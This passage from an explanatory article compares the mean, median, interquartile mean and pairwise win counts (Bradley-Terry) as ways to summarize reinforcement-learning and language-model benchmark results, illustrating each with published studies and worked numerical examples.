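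Even a time limit can hide failures. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. When Patterson and colleagues stopped attempts after 200 steps instead of 10,000, another algorithm, EQRC, appeared better and more consistent because the shorter limit reduced the penalty for getting stuck.

Their clearest example is PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, where about 5% of DQN runs end with a very low score. The probability that ten runs include none of these is

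$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

In the example sample of ten runs, every run went well, so the average was too high and the variation looked too small. Four of the confidence intervals missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs. The bootstrap didn't help because it can only redraw runs already in the sample. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which makes very few assumptions, included the true mean. But it was so wide that distinguishing DQN from a rival algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

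Their remedy was to use more runs. In this example, about 20 were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average. But by the same arithmetic, 36% of samples of 20 runs and 21% of samples of 30 contain no failures, and it takes 59 runs to bring that figure below 5%. Patterson and colleagues also warn that 30 runs can be too few when scores are heavily skewed.

A related experiment supports the warning. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms 250 times in each environment and at each setting, and used the results to establish the correct ranking. They then simulated 10,000 research papers that each used fewer runs:

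| Environment | Wrong ranking with 10 runs | With 30 runs | With 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuddleWorld | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| Acrobot | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rare failures contribute to these errors, and so does tuning, because each simulated paper had to choose the best settings for each algorithm from the same few runs.

### When the mean matches no run

Critics of the mean object that it may not describe any run. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car and found a mean return of about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250. If every agent had scored exactly −450 or −250, one in eight would have had to score −250 to produce that mean.

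The 2024 benchmark paper gives a starker example from Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of 250 DQN runs scored around 20, no better than random actions, and about 30% scored around 250, so the mean is about 90. Patterson and colleagues point out that readers could conclude from this that DQN usually learns something mediocre, when it usually fails.

But the median is no better here. It would be around 20, which would not show that three runs in ten did far better. Any single number describes two separate groups poorly. The mean at least gives the right expected total for someone who trains many agents.

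A harder objection is that two systems can have the same mean and still be very unequal in practice. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that makes breakfast. Policy A cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs 15% of the time, while policy B always cooks a decent one. Both have the same expected return, but most people would prefer B because A burns the eggs about once a week. The expected total is the right criterion for someone who can absorb the bad outcomes, such as a company that spreads its costs over thousands of tasks, but a poor one for a user who runs the system once or cannot tolerate a single serious failure.

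Estimating a mean also takes more data. In the lognormal example, the standard error of the mean difference in cost on 100 tasks is about $0.90, so a test of the mean would often miss the true gap of $1.38. By the usual normal approximation, detecting that gap 80% of the time takes roughly 330 tasks. The problem is low power more than false positives, which the t test kept close to 5% on skewed samples of 30 in the simulations by Rochon and colleagues. The sign test would need only about 190 tasks to detect that A is cheaper on most of them, but A has the higher mean cost, so an analyst who chose a supplier by that test would pick the system that costs more overall.

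### What defenders of the mean add to it

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed, and simulations make it easy to pair precisely. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment. With a single shared seed, two neural networks of different sizes use different amounts of random numbers during setup, so the two agents start in different places. A separate environment seed gives both agents the same starting positions.

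A confidence interval shows how precisely the analyst knows the mean, and with enough runs it shrinks towards zero width. It doesn't show how much the runs vary. For that, Patterson and colleagues recommend a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains at least a chosen share $\beta$ of all the runs the algorithm could produce, with a chosen level of confidence. It needs no assumption that scores are normal. With $n$ runs in order of score, the interval from the $r$-th lowest to the $r$-th highest contains at least a share $\beta$ with confidence

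$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{2r-1}\binom{n}{i}(1-\beta)^i\,\beta^{\,n-i}$$

With 50 runs, the number used on Mountain Car, an interval covering 90% of runs at 95% confidence has to stretch from the worst run to the best. An interval covering 70% of runs at the same confidence can go from the fifth worst to the fifth best. With fewer than 46 runs, no interval of this type can cover 90% of runs at 95% confidence.

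Even this can miss rare failures. As the number of runs grows, the ends of a 90% interval approach the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the interval can exclude a failure that happens in fewer than one run in 20. Covering 99% of runs takes at least 473 runs.

Flageat and colleagues prefer to keep a single score and subtract a penalty for spread:

$$\mathrm{LCB} = P - \alpha\,\sigma$$

Here $P$ is the mean return, $\sigma$ measures the spread of the returns, and $\alpha$ is a number the user picks. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is the mean. The recommended $\sigma$ is the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the returns from their own median, because outliers barely affect it.

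That choice undermines their own example, because a penalty for rare disasters has to use a measure that responds to them. Suppose a superb breakfast is worth 10 points, burned eggs 0, and policy B's breakfast 8.5. Since 85% of policy A's breakfasts are worth 10, its median is 10 and its median absolute deviation is zero, so both policies score 8.5 whatever the value of $\alpha$. The standard deviation, which Flageat and colleagues also test, is 3.6 points for policy A, so with $\alpha = 1$ policy A scores 4.9 against B's 8.5.

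When a single failure is unacceptable, Patterson and colleagues suggest reporting the worst performance after the learning phase. Their examples are an agent that lands a helicopter and one that chooses medical treatments, where a good average could hide very poor treatment for some patients. Reporting the worst performance instead of the mean can change which system an analyst picks. When Patterson and colleagues varied DQN's step size (how far each update changes the network) on Cartpole, $2^{-9}$ gave the highest mean, $2^{-10}$ gave the best top scores, and $2^{-7}$ was best at avoiding catastrophic failure.

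## The case for trimming the extremes: the interquartile mean

A *trimmed mean* is the average of the scores that remain after the analyst drops the same share from each end of the list. Its supporters want something less fragile than the mean that still uses the size of most scores, which the median does not. With the scores in ascending order, $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$, and a share $\gamma$ to drop from each end, it is

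$$\bar x_\gamma = \frac{1}{n-2g}\sum_{i=g+1}^{n-g} x_{(i)}, \qquad g=\lfloor \gamma n\rfloor$$

The trimmed mean is the ordinary mean when $\gamma$ = 0. When $\gamma$ is just under 50%, only the middle one or two values remain, so it is the median. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the trimmed mean with $\gamma$ = 25%.

In ascending order, the eleven differences are −20, −12, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A quarter of eleven is 2.75, which rounds down to two, so the IQM leaves out −20 and −12 at one end and 3 and 4 at the other. The remaining seven add up to 14, and their average is 2.0. Other amounts of trimming give these results:

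| Values dropped at each end | Values left | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 11 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 9 | +0.56 |
| 2 (the IQM) | 7 | +2.00 |
| 3 | 5 | +2.00 |
| 5 (the median) | 1 | +2.00 |

Dropping one value from each end is enough to put A ahead. The IQM also puts A ahead, as the median does, because it leaves out both of A's bad losses.

However, A's lead is uncertain. When the bootstrap redraws eleven items from these eleven, about 32% of the samples contain the −12 and the −20 three or more times in total. Trimming the two lowest values then leaves at least one large loss in the average, so the 95% interval for the IQM extends well below zero.

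Papers handle the boundary differently. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write the low-level routines that run mathematical operations on AI chips, counts fractions of values. For the eleven differences, this means dropping exactly 2.75 values from each end, and the result is again 2.0. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) averages every score from the first quartile to the third, including ties. The usual method of computing quartiles gives 1 and 3 here, so all three 3s stay in and the result is 2.125. The choice matters only in small samples with many ties.

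As with the median, the IQM of the paired differences can favour a different system than the difference between the two systems' IQMs. In the earlier five-item table, where B wins four items out of five, the IQM of the paired differences is +1 in B's favour. But A's IQM is 7.67 and B's is 7.33, so the difference between the IQMs favours A.

### The Atari study that made the IQM popular

The IQM owes its place in AI evaluation to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Since the games use different points systems, researchers convert each result to a *human-normalized score*:

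$$\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score}-\text{random player's score}}$$

A score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches an average human. Most earlier papers trained each algorithm three or five times per game. They averaged the runs within each game and reported the median of the 26 averages so that one easy game would not dominate the result.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games. They then drew random samples of 3 to 100 runs, 100,000 times, to see what a paper with that many runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher.

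One experiment tested how many runs a reliable comparison needs by comparing two sets of runs of the algorithm SPR, one of which had its scores raised by a known percentage. With the median, it took about 25 runs to establish a 25% gain and 100 runs to establish a 10% gain. Without any artificial gain, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. The IQM established the same gains with far fewer runs.

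The median was also biased in small samples, so it was wrong on average as well as noisy. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 on one game and 1.0 on another, while on a third it scores 0 in three runs out of four and 2 in the fourth. The three true averages are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 three times in four and 1.0 otherwise, which averages 0.4. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs. That is about 36% of SPR's lead over its rival DrQ, so the number of runs alone could account for a good part of a published improvement.

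### What the median and the IQM leave out

Agarwal and colleagues also object that an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. Suppose an agent's normalized scores on eight games are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2 and 4.0.

| Change to the scores | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The highest score doubles to 8.0 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
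| The three lowest scores fall to 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The two lowest scores fall to 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The IQM is robust to the one huge score and drops when the scores on three games collapse, so it does better than the mean or the median on this example. But when only the two lowest scores fall to zero, the IQM stays at 0.60, because those games were already in the quarter that it leaves out. Scores in the lowest quarter of games can fall to zero without changing the IQM, and scores in nearly the whole lower half can do so without changing the median.

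In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the analyst pools the runs from all games before trimming. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the IQM is the average of the middle 130 of the 260 scores. Trimming can therefore drop runs from a weak game as well as a single bad run on a good game.

### Intervals from a few runs per game

Three runs of one game are too few for an ordinary bootstrap. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend a *stratified bootstrap*, which combines the evidence from all the games:

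1. For each game separately, redraw as many runs as the original experiment had, with replacement.
2. Pool the redrawn runs from all the games and compute the IQM.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the stored IQMs as the 95% interval.

Agarwal and Castro (2021) point out in *RLiable*, their introduction to the method's software library, that three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores. Resampling within each game keeps the mix of games constant, so a sample can't contain five Pong scores by chance.

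Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals against 200 runs of DER. For both the IQM and the median, the intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. They also warn against judging two algorithms by whether their intervals overlap. The analyst should compute an interval for the difference between the algorithms.

Every resample uses the same games, so the interval reflects random variation between training runs but not the choice of games. Even a very narrow interval can give little information about how the algorithms would compare on other games.

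### Performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues don't offer the IQM as a complete report. They recommend publishing it with a *performance profile*, a curve that shows, for every possible score $\tau$, the share of runs that beat it. With $M$ games, $N$ runs per game and a score $x_{m,n}$ for each run, the height of the curve is

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\#\{(m,n) : x_{m,n} > \tau\}}{MN}$$

where the numerator is the number of runs, over all the games, that score above $\tau$. Readers can find the other statistics on the same curve. The median of the pooled runs is the score at which the curve crosses 0.5. If no score is negative, the area under the whole curve is the mean, and twice the area of the horizontal band between the heights 0.25 and 0.75 is the IQM. A single freak run can move the curve at any point by at most $1/MN$, or 1 part in 260 for ten runs on 26 games.

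If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, almost any reasonable summary will rank it higher. On large benchmarks the curves usually cross. Agarwal and colleagues found this on Atari 200M, a longer version of the benchmark with 55 games, where the algorithms ranked differently by mean, median and IQM. The algorithm IQN had a higher curve than Rainbow at scores of 2 or more and a lower one at scores under 2, so a summary that gives more weight to very high scores will rank IQN above Rainbow.

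The mean was especially sensitive to outliers on this benchmark. Two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalized scores above 50 on the game James Bond. One such score adds more than 0.9 to an average over 55 games, and an algorithm that played every game at human level would average only 1.

### When the extremes are failed runs

The strongest argument against the IQM applies to repeated runs of one algorithm on one task. Patterson and colleagues, whose work on DQN's rare failures supports keeping the mean, warn researchers to ask whether they wanted to know the IQM or chose it for the convenience of using fewer runs.

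Trimming can hide frequent failures. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. If, for simplicity, a failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores 1, the mean is 0.70 and the median is 1. The IQM drops 25 failures and 25 successes, which leaves 5 failures among 50 runs and an IQM of 0.90. If only 25% of the runs had failed, the IQM would be 1, the same as for an algorithm that never failed.

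As with the mean, a confidence interval around the IQM doesn't show how much the runs vary. Tanaka and Mahmood call this interval one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty but consider it a misuse to present it as a measure of variation. For that, they propose the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores. In the simplified pendulum example, the IQM would be 0.90 and this measure would be 100%, which would show readers how widely the runs vary.

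Trimming can also understate a real improvement. If a method improves by collapsing less often, most of the gain is among the low scores that the analyst drops. In the simplified pendulum example, cutting failures from 30% of runs to 10% would raise the mean by 0.20 but the IQM by only 0.10.

### When the extremes are whole tasks

Defenders of the IQM reply that its inventors meant it for collections of tasks. Patterson and colleagues accept this and report that Agarwal and colleagues confirmed it to them. Some Atari games, such as Pong, are nearly trivial for current agents, and others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are nearly impossible without prior knowledge. Neither kind helps distinguish two agents, and an easy game can add a lot to the mean. Leaving out both kinds focuses the comparison on the games where agents differ.

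Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the IQM for removing entire games instead of stray runs. In their Atari 100k data, with five runs per game, nearly all the runs of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull are in the top quarter of scores, and nearly all those of Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway are in the bottom quarter. Four earlier agents averaged 0.014 on Seaquest, and tripling that score would not change the IQM. Lim and colleagues argue that this encourages researchers to give up on the hardest games.

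Their main example is DIAMOND, an agent that practises inside a learned simulation of each game. Its mean normalized score of 1.46 suggests that it plays better than people. Lim and colleagues split the 26 games into two halves by how well the four earlier agents had done. DIAMOND's average was 21 times higher on the half that suits agents than on the half that suits humans, where it did worse than any of the four. Those figures imply averages of about 2.8 and 0.13. DIAMOND led on almost all the usual summaries, including the IQM, but none of them showed this difference between the halves.

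They propose combining the averages of the two halves, $a$ and $h$, with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{Sym-HNS} = \frac{2ah}{a+h}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. Averages of 1 and 10 have a harmonic mean of 1.82, although their arithmetic mean is 5.5. DIAMOND's harmonic mean would be about 0.25. Lim and colleagues take ordinary averages within each half first, because a harmonic mean taken directly over all 26 games would be zero if any score were zero and meaningless if any were negative.

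This only partly fixes the problem. Within each half, games with large scores still have more influence on the ordinary mean, so doubling the earlier agents' score of 0.014 on Seaquest would raise the average for its half by only 0.001. The result also depends on how the games are split, which could change with a different set of earlier agents. Lim and colleagues introduced the measure together with their own agent, JEDI, which ranks first on it but second to DIAMOND on the mean and the IQM.

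Whether trimming games is right depends on what the games are meant to measure. If they are interchangeable samples of a general ability, leaving out those that cannot distinguish the agents does little harm, but if each game tests something different, the IQM leaves out the abilities that agents have yet to acquire. Either way, the middle half may contain different games for two algorithms, so comparing their IQMs may mean comparing their results on different games.

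Averaging the runs within each game before trimming across games would keep failed runs in the calculation for the games that aren't trimmed. But it would bring back the small-sample bias that affects the median of game averages, which is partly why Agarwal and colleagues pool the runs.

### The IQM in 2026

The IQM is now routine on Atari 100k. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) uses it as the headline score because Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate the mean. Its new agent, MeanQ-BBF, beats Scaled BBF on 19 of the 26 games and has a 34% higher IQM. The paper's performance profile shows that the new agent's advantage is clearest on games of medium difficulty, which count most towards an IQM.

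The choice is less settled outside reinforcement learning. *KernelGenBench* reports the IQM and the median, but its main tables use the *geometric mean*, which averages logarithms and suits ratios such as speedups.

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, give an unusually clear case of trimming changing a ranking. SUN is a method for exploring an unfamiliar environment, in which the agent picks goals that are both new to it and within reach. Yang and colleagues ran it 20 times in each of 13 environments, along with three variants and three older methods, and measured how much of each environment the agent covered over the course of training. The mean and median columns below come from their average score for each environment:

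| Method | IQM of all runs | Mean of 13 averages | Median of 13 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.870 |
| SUN, additive variant | 0.841 | 0.766 | 0.825 |
| SUN, per-step variant | 0.835 | 0.776 | 0.826 |
| SUN, episodic variant | 0.825 | 0.746 | 0.849 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.784 |

The additive variant, which adds the scores for novelty and reachability instead of multiplying them, ranks second by the IQM, third by the mean and fifth by the median. Yang and colleagues trace this to some runs in the two hardest mazes where the variant collapsed, which the IQM drops. In the AntMaze-H maze, the variant's average coverage was 0.091, with a standard deviation of 0.249, compared with 0.323 for SUN.

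Although the median resists extremes, failed runs affect it here because it is a median of averages. In a maze called PointMaze-H, bad runs pulled the additive variant's average down to 0.774, which moved it from the upper half of the variant's 13 averages to the lower half and reduced the median. If the variant had matched SUN's 0.939 there, its median would have been 0.869 instead of 0.825, enough for second place.

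Yang and colleagues take the episode as a reason to prefer the IQM, since it describes typical performance without either tail driving the result. Someone who has to train one agent for a hard maze would conclude the opposite, because a method that sometimes collapses is riskier than its second place suggests. SUN ranks first on all three measures, so the dispute doesn't affect the paper's main claim.

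Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, on 114 datasets. They summarized the results with the IQM and the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target (here, the performance of the person or program that produced the data). On the 49 datasets that allowed a comparison with the original implementations, careful tuning of the settings changed the order of the algorithms, moving IQL ahead of BCQ on both measures.

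The choice of datasets also affected which algorithm came first. On the 57 datasets for continuous control, such as robot movement, an algorithm called ACT led on both measures. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of each of several sizes. An algorithm other than ACT won on both measures in 24.7% of the subsets with 10 datasets, 20.8% of those with 15 and 15.5% of those with 20. They also found subsets of 10 and 12 datasets on which two other algorithms, DT and BCQ, won by a clear margin. Since many published comparisons use about a dozen datasets, a researcher could report a sound IQM with a narrow interval and still identify the wrong algorithm as the best.

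## The case for counting wins item by item

The mean, the median and the IQM usually summarize each system separately. In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues object that this discards the pairing of scores by item. They would instead count how often system A scores higher than system B on the same item.

Suppose A scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five items and B scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1. Their means, medians and IQMs are equal because they have the same scores in a different order, yet B wins four of the five items. A defender of the mean would reply that the systems are equal, because B's four one-point wins are offset by its four-point loss on the last item.

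### When each method ranks the better system first

Peyrard and colleagues assume that every system has an underlying strength, and they call a method consistent if it ranks the stronger system first. When A is stronger than B, their proposition gives these conditions:

| Method | Ranks A first exactly when |
|---|---|
| Mean | A's mean score is higher than B's |
| Median | A's median score is higher than B's |
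| Counting wins | the median of the differences, A minus B, is above zero |

The conditions for the mean and the median are true by definition. If there are no ties, the condition for wins holds because the median difference is positive when A scores higher on more than half of the items. In the earlier example of 1,000 right-or-wrong questions, most of them ties, A wins the count although the median difference is zero.

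None of the three conditions implies another, so the proposition doesn't show which method to trust. That depends on what "stronger" means. Peyrard and colleagues argue that if the mean is right and the win count is wrong, the better system must have scored lower on most items, and that this is odd enough to cast doubt on the test itself. Their argument is persuasive if "stronger" means doing better on a typical item. But in the earlier example with lognormal costs, system A was cheaper on most tasks and still cost far more in total, though the measurements were sound.

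### From two systems to many

The *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952, turns wins into a ranking. It gives each system $i$ a positive strength $\lambda_i$ and sets the probability that system $i$ beats system $j$ on an item at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

The analyst picks the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. With two systems, the estimated probability that A beats B is A's share of the untied items, which is 9/11 or about 0.82 in the eleven-item example. The ranking therefore depends only on which system has more wins, which the sign test also examines.

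With more systems, let $\omega_{ij}$ be the number of items on which $i$ scores higher than $j$. The strengths maximize

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} \omega_{ij}\left[\log \lambda_i - \log(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)\right]$$

Peyrard and colleagues find them step by step:

1. Give each system a starting strength.
2. Divide each system's total wins by $\sum_{j\neq i} (\omega_{ij}+\omega_{ji})/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$ to get its new strength.
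3. Rescale the new strengths so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths stop changing.

The fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts exactly as many wins for each system as the system actually has. If every pair of systems is compared on the same number of items, and a tie counts as half a win for each side, the model ranks systems by total wins. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this. When every LLM was compared with every other on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry model and the plain share of wins agreed equally well with a human ranking, to four decimal places. In *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for building interactive data dashboards, the two methods ranked eight models in the same order.

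The statistical model is more useful when some pairs of systems are compared more often than others. On the website Arena, people enter a prompt and vote for one of two models' answers, which gives wins but no item scores. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fits the statistical model to these votes, counting a tie as half a win for each system and giving less weight to pairs that come up often.

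### How often the choice changes the winner

Peyrard and colleagues first compared the mean, the median and counting wins on 2,880 simulated set-ups in which they knew the true strengths. They varied the number of systems (2 to 50), items (10 to 200) and item types (1 to 10), and the share of outliers (0, 1 or 2.5%). Item types could be easy and hard questions, for example. With one type and no outliers, all three methods recovered the true order about equally well. Outliers harmed the mean and mixed item types harmed the median, but counting wins was robust to both.

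However, the design of the simulations favours counting wins. The outliers came from randomly shuffling the systems' scores on an item, so an extreme score carried no information about which system was better. Peyrard and colleagues also describe the systems as having the same relative strength on every item type, which excludes cases where a system loses narrowly on most items and wins heavily on a few.

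They then reanalysed 296 real set-ups from translation, summarization, image captioning and dialogue, with 18 metrics and 73,471 pairs of systems:

| Methods compared | Pairs in a different order | Different best system | Different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and wins | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and wins | 9% | 41% | 55% |

The paper's abstract says that the choice of method changes the best system in about 30% of set-ups, but doesn't explain the figure. It may be a rounded average of 18%, 40% and 41%, which is 33%. The three methods fail to agree on one winner in a larger share of set-ups, at least 41%. That share can't be much above 50%, because the three percentages add up to 99 and each such set-up counts in at least two of the three comparisons.

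Some of the disagreement is noise, since three of the summarization datasets have only 44 to 48 items each. The rest arises because the methods measure different things, and more data would not remove it. Larger test sets brought the methods closer together, but wins still disagreed with the mean and the median on about 10% of pairs. On the captioning data, which has 40,504 items, the best system by wins always differed from the best by mean under the metric BLEU, but differed only 3% of the time under ROUGE, another metric based on shared words.

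The choice of test also affects which differences count as significant. The paired t test found a significant difference for 41% of system pairs, the Wilcoxon test for 40% and the sign test for 35%. *Mood's median test*, which compares two medians as if the scores came from unrelated sets of items, found one for only 21%. This illustrates how much power an analyst can lose by ignoring the pairing. These rates don't show which test is most accurate, because nobody knows which systems truly differ, and a high rate could come from false positives. But extreme scores increase the standard error in a t test, so its high rate suggests that they rarely dominated the mean in this data.

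The ranking also depends on the method used to count wins. Peyrard and colleagues repeated the analysis with Elo, a rating system from chess, and TrueSkill, a similar one from video games. The Bradley-Terry model and Elo ranked different systems first in 38% of set-ups, almost as often as Bradley-Terry and the mean did. For Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill, the figure was 53%. Elo and TrueSkill update the ratings after each result, so the order of the items can affect the final ratings. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) left out both methods for this reason.

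### Wins and weak judges

Gao and colleagues provide some support for counting wins. They had language models act as judges and grade the answers of 18 other models, and then ranked the 18 from the same grades in different ways. The table shows the Spearman correlation of each ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, as Arena was called at the time:

| Prompts | Judge | Wins | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
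| AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AlpacaEval | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Arena Hard | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Arena Hard | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Arena Hard | GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Arena Hard | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Wins did better than the mean in five of the eight rows, by a wide margin in two of them. Gao and colleagues explain that weaker judges give nearly the same grade to most answers, so the averages hardly differ, whereas even a slight preference on a single prompt counts as a win. The mean did slightly better with the two stronger judges on Arena Hard, and much better with Mixtral. The comparison also favours wins because Chatbot Arena's ranking is itself computed from wins, using a Bradley-Terry model.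 The judges are from 2023 and 2024, so nearly identical grades may be less of a problem with current models.

### Many small wins and a few large losses

A win counts the same whatever its size. In the eleven-item example, A's strength is 9 and B's is 2, whether A's two losses total 32 points or 32,000.

Levtsov and Ustalov found a real case where counting wins misleads. They compared nine models that estimate the probability that a comment is toxic. The model closest to the right answer, which was the majority vote of the nine models, won each comparison. One model, XGBoost, output only 0 or 1. When it was right, it beat any model that had output 0.95, and when it was wrong, it lost by the largest possible margin. XGBoost was the least accurate of the nine, at 75.4% against 89.5% for the best, but the Bradley-Terry model ranked it first. After every output was rounded to 0 or 1, XGBoost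 came last. Levtsov and Ustalov therefore recommend counting wins only among models whose outputs have a similar range.

Suppose system A scores 0.01 lower than system B on 90 easy items and 0.40 higher on 10 hard ones. A's mean is 0.031 higher, but B wins 90 items to 10. Peyrard and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. They reply that anyone who thinks A is better should admit that the test set is unrepresentative, and that if hard items matter more, most of the items should be hard.

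This reply confuses how common an item is with how much it matters. If one in ten real requests is hard, a test set with one hard item in ten is representative, and adding hard items until they are the majority would make it less so. A better solution is to weight the items explicitly. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines the win rate relative to a chosen distribution of prompts. A model that wins on one prompt with probability 0.9 and on another with probability 0.6 has a win rate of 0.75 if the two prompts have equal weight. For A to lead in the example above, each hard item would need more than nine times the weight of an easy one. The analyst would have to judge how much the hard items matter, but if the scores are in dollars or hours, the sizes of the differences already indicate this.

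The reply is stronger for metrics like BLEU, where it is unclear whether a gain of 0.40 on one sentence is worth forty gains of 0.01. For these metrics, the direction of the difference may be more reliable than its size. Peyrard and colleagues also released Pairformance, a tool that plots the paired differences so that analysts can spot such cases.

The same choice arises with rare failures. Levtsov and Ustalov damaged copies of six systems that rewrite text to reverse its emotional tone, adding long random strings to 5% of each copy's outputs. Ranked by average edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn an output into the reference text, MICE came second of the twelve systems and its damaged copy eighth. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they came fourth and sixth. Levtsov and Ustalov see the smaller drop as an advantage because a promising system can recover from a few bad outputs,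 but they also advise using several metrics or filtering out the extreme cases. The more stable Bradley-Terry ranking is misleading for a user who receives gibberish one time in 20.

### Adding a third system

A system's mean doesn't depend on which other systems are in the comparison, but its place in a ranking by wins can. Peyrard and colleagues give an example in which A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three items and B scores 2, 3 and 1, so B wins two items to one. If C joins with scores of 3, 1 and 2, then B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by two items to one, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength. (The paper prints C's scores as 3, 2 and 1, which would leave B ahead.)

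Adding new systems can even reverse the order of A and B. In the eleven-item example, A beats B by nine items to two. Suppose a system C scores between A and B on the two items that A loses, and below both on the rest. C then loses to B on all eleven items but to A on only nine. With four such systems in the ranking, B has 46 wins and A has 45, so B moves ahead of A although neither system's scores have changed.

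Total wins are a form of *Borda count*, an election method in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces several weaknesses of Bradley-Terry leaderboards to this link. When there are many systems, total wins partly reflect the size of a difference, because more rivals can fall between two scores that are far apart. How much the size counts depends on which rivals are in the ranking.

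Peyrard and colleagues reply that they searched their real data for groups of three systems that behave like their example and found none with more than ten items. They add that no method can avoid every such flaw, citing a 1950 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. They also point out that the problem disappears if analysts compare only two systems at a time.

Arrow's theorem is a weak defence of counting wins, because it covers only methods that use nothing but the order of the systems on each item. The mean also uses the sizes of the scores, and adding system C never changes how it orders A and B. Peyrard and colleagues object that a single extreme item can be a "dictator" over the mean, but Arrow's dictator is one fixed voter who decides the outcome whatever the others prefer.

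The search of real data is reassuring when every system answers every item, but less so for arenas, where some pairs of systems are compared more often than others. Fleisig and colleagues examined more than 100,000 votes from LMArena (now Arena) and found that including or excluding one family of models could move another model by one to four places. For 42% of models, the presence of one particular rival raised their rank by at least one place. Removing the same number of votes at random produced some of this movement, but not all. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) studied seven sets of pairwise comparisons and found that removing influential models can reorder much of a leaderboard.

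Rankings based on counting wins can be unstable simply because the top systems are nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top model of an arena. When all votes involving the second-placed model were excluded first, changing the top model required removing 38 votes. The original top two were almost level, and so narrow a lead would also be fragile under the mean.

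HELM, a set of language-model benchmarks from Stanford University, first adopted the mean win rate because its tests used metrics with different scales, according to Gordienko and colleagues. In 2025, HELM Capabilities ranked models by mean score instead, because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison and could change with tiny differences in score. Comparing two systems at a time, as Peyrard and colleagues suggest, avoids the dependence on other models but may produce a cycle with no winner, as with A, B and C above. Gordienko and colleagues found no such cycle at the top of MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard, where one model beat each of the others on a majority of tasks.

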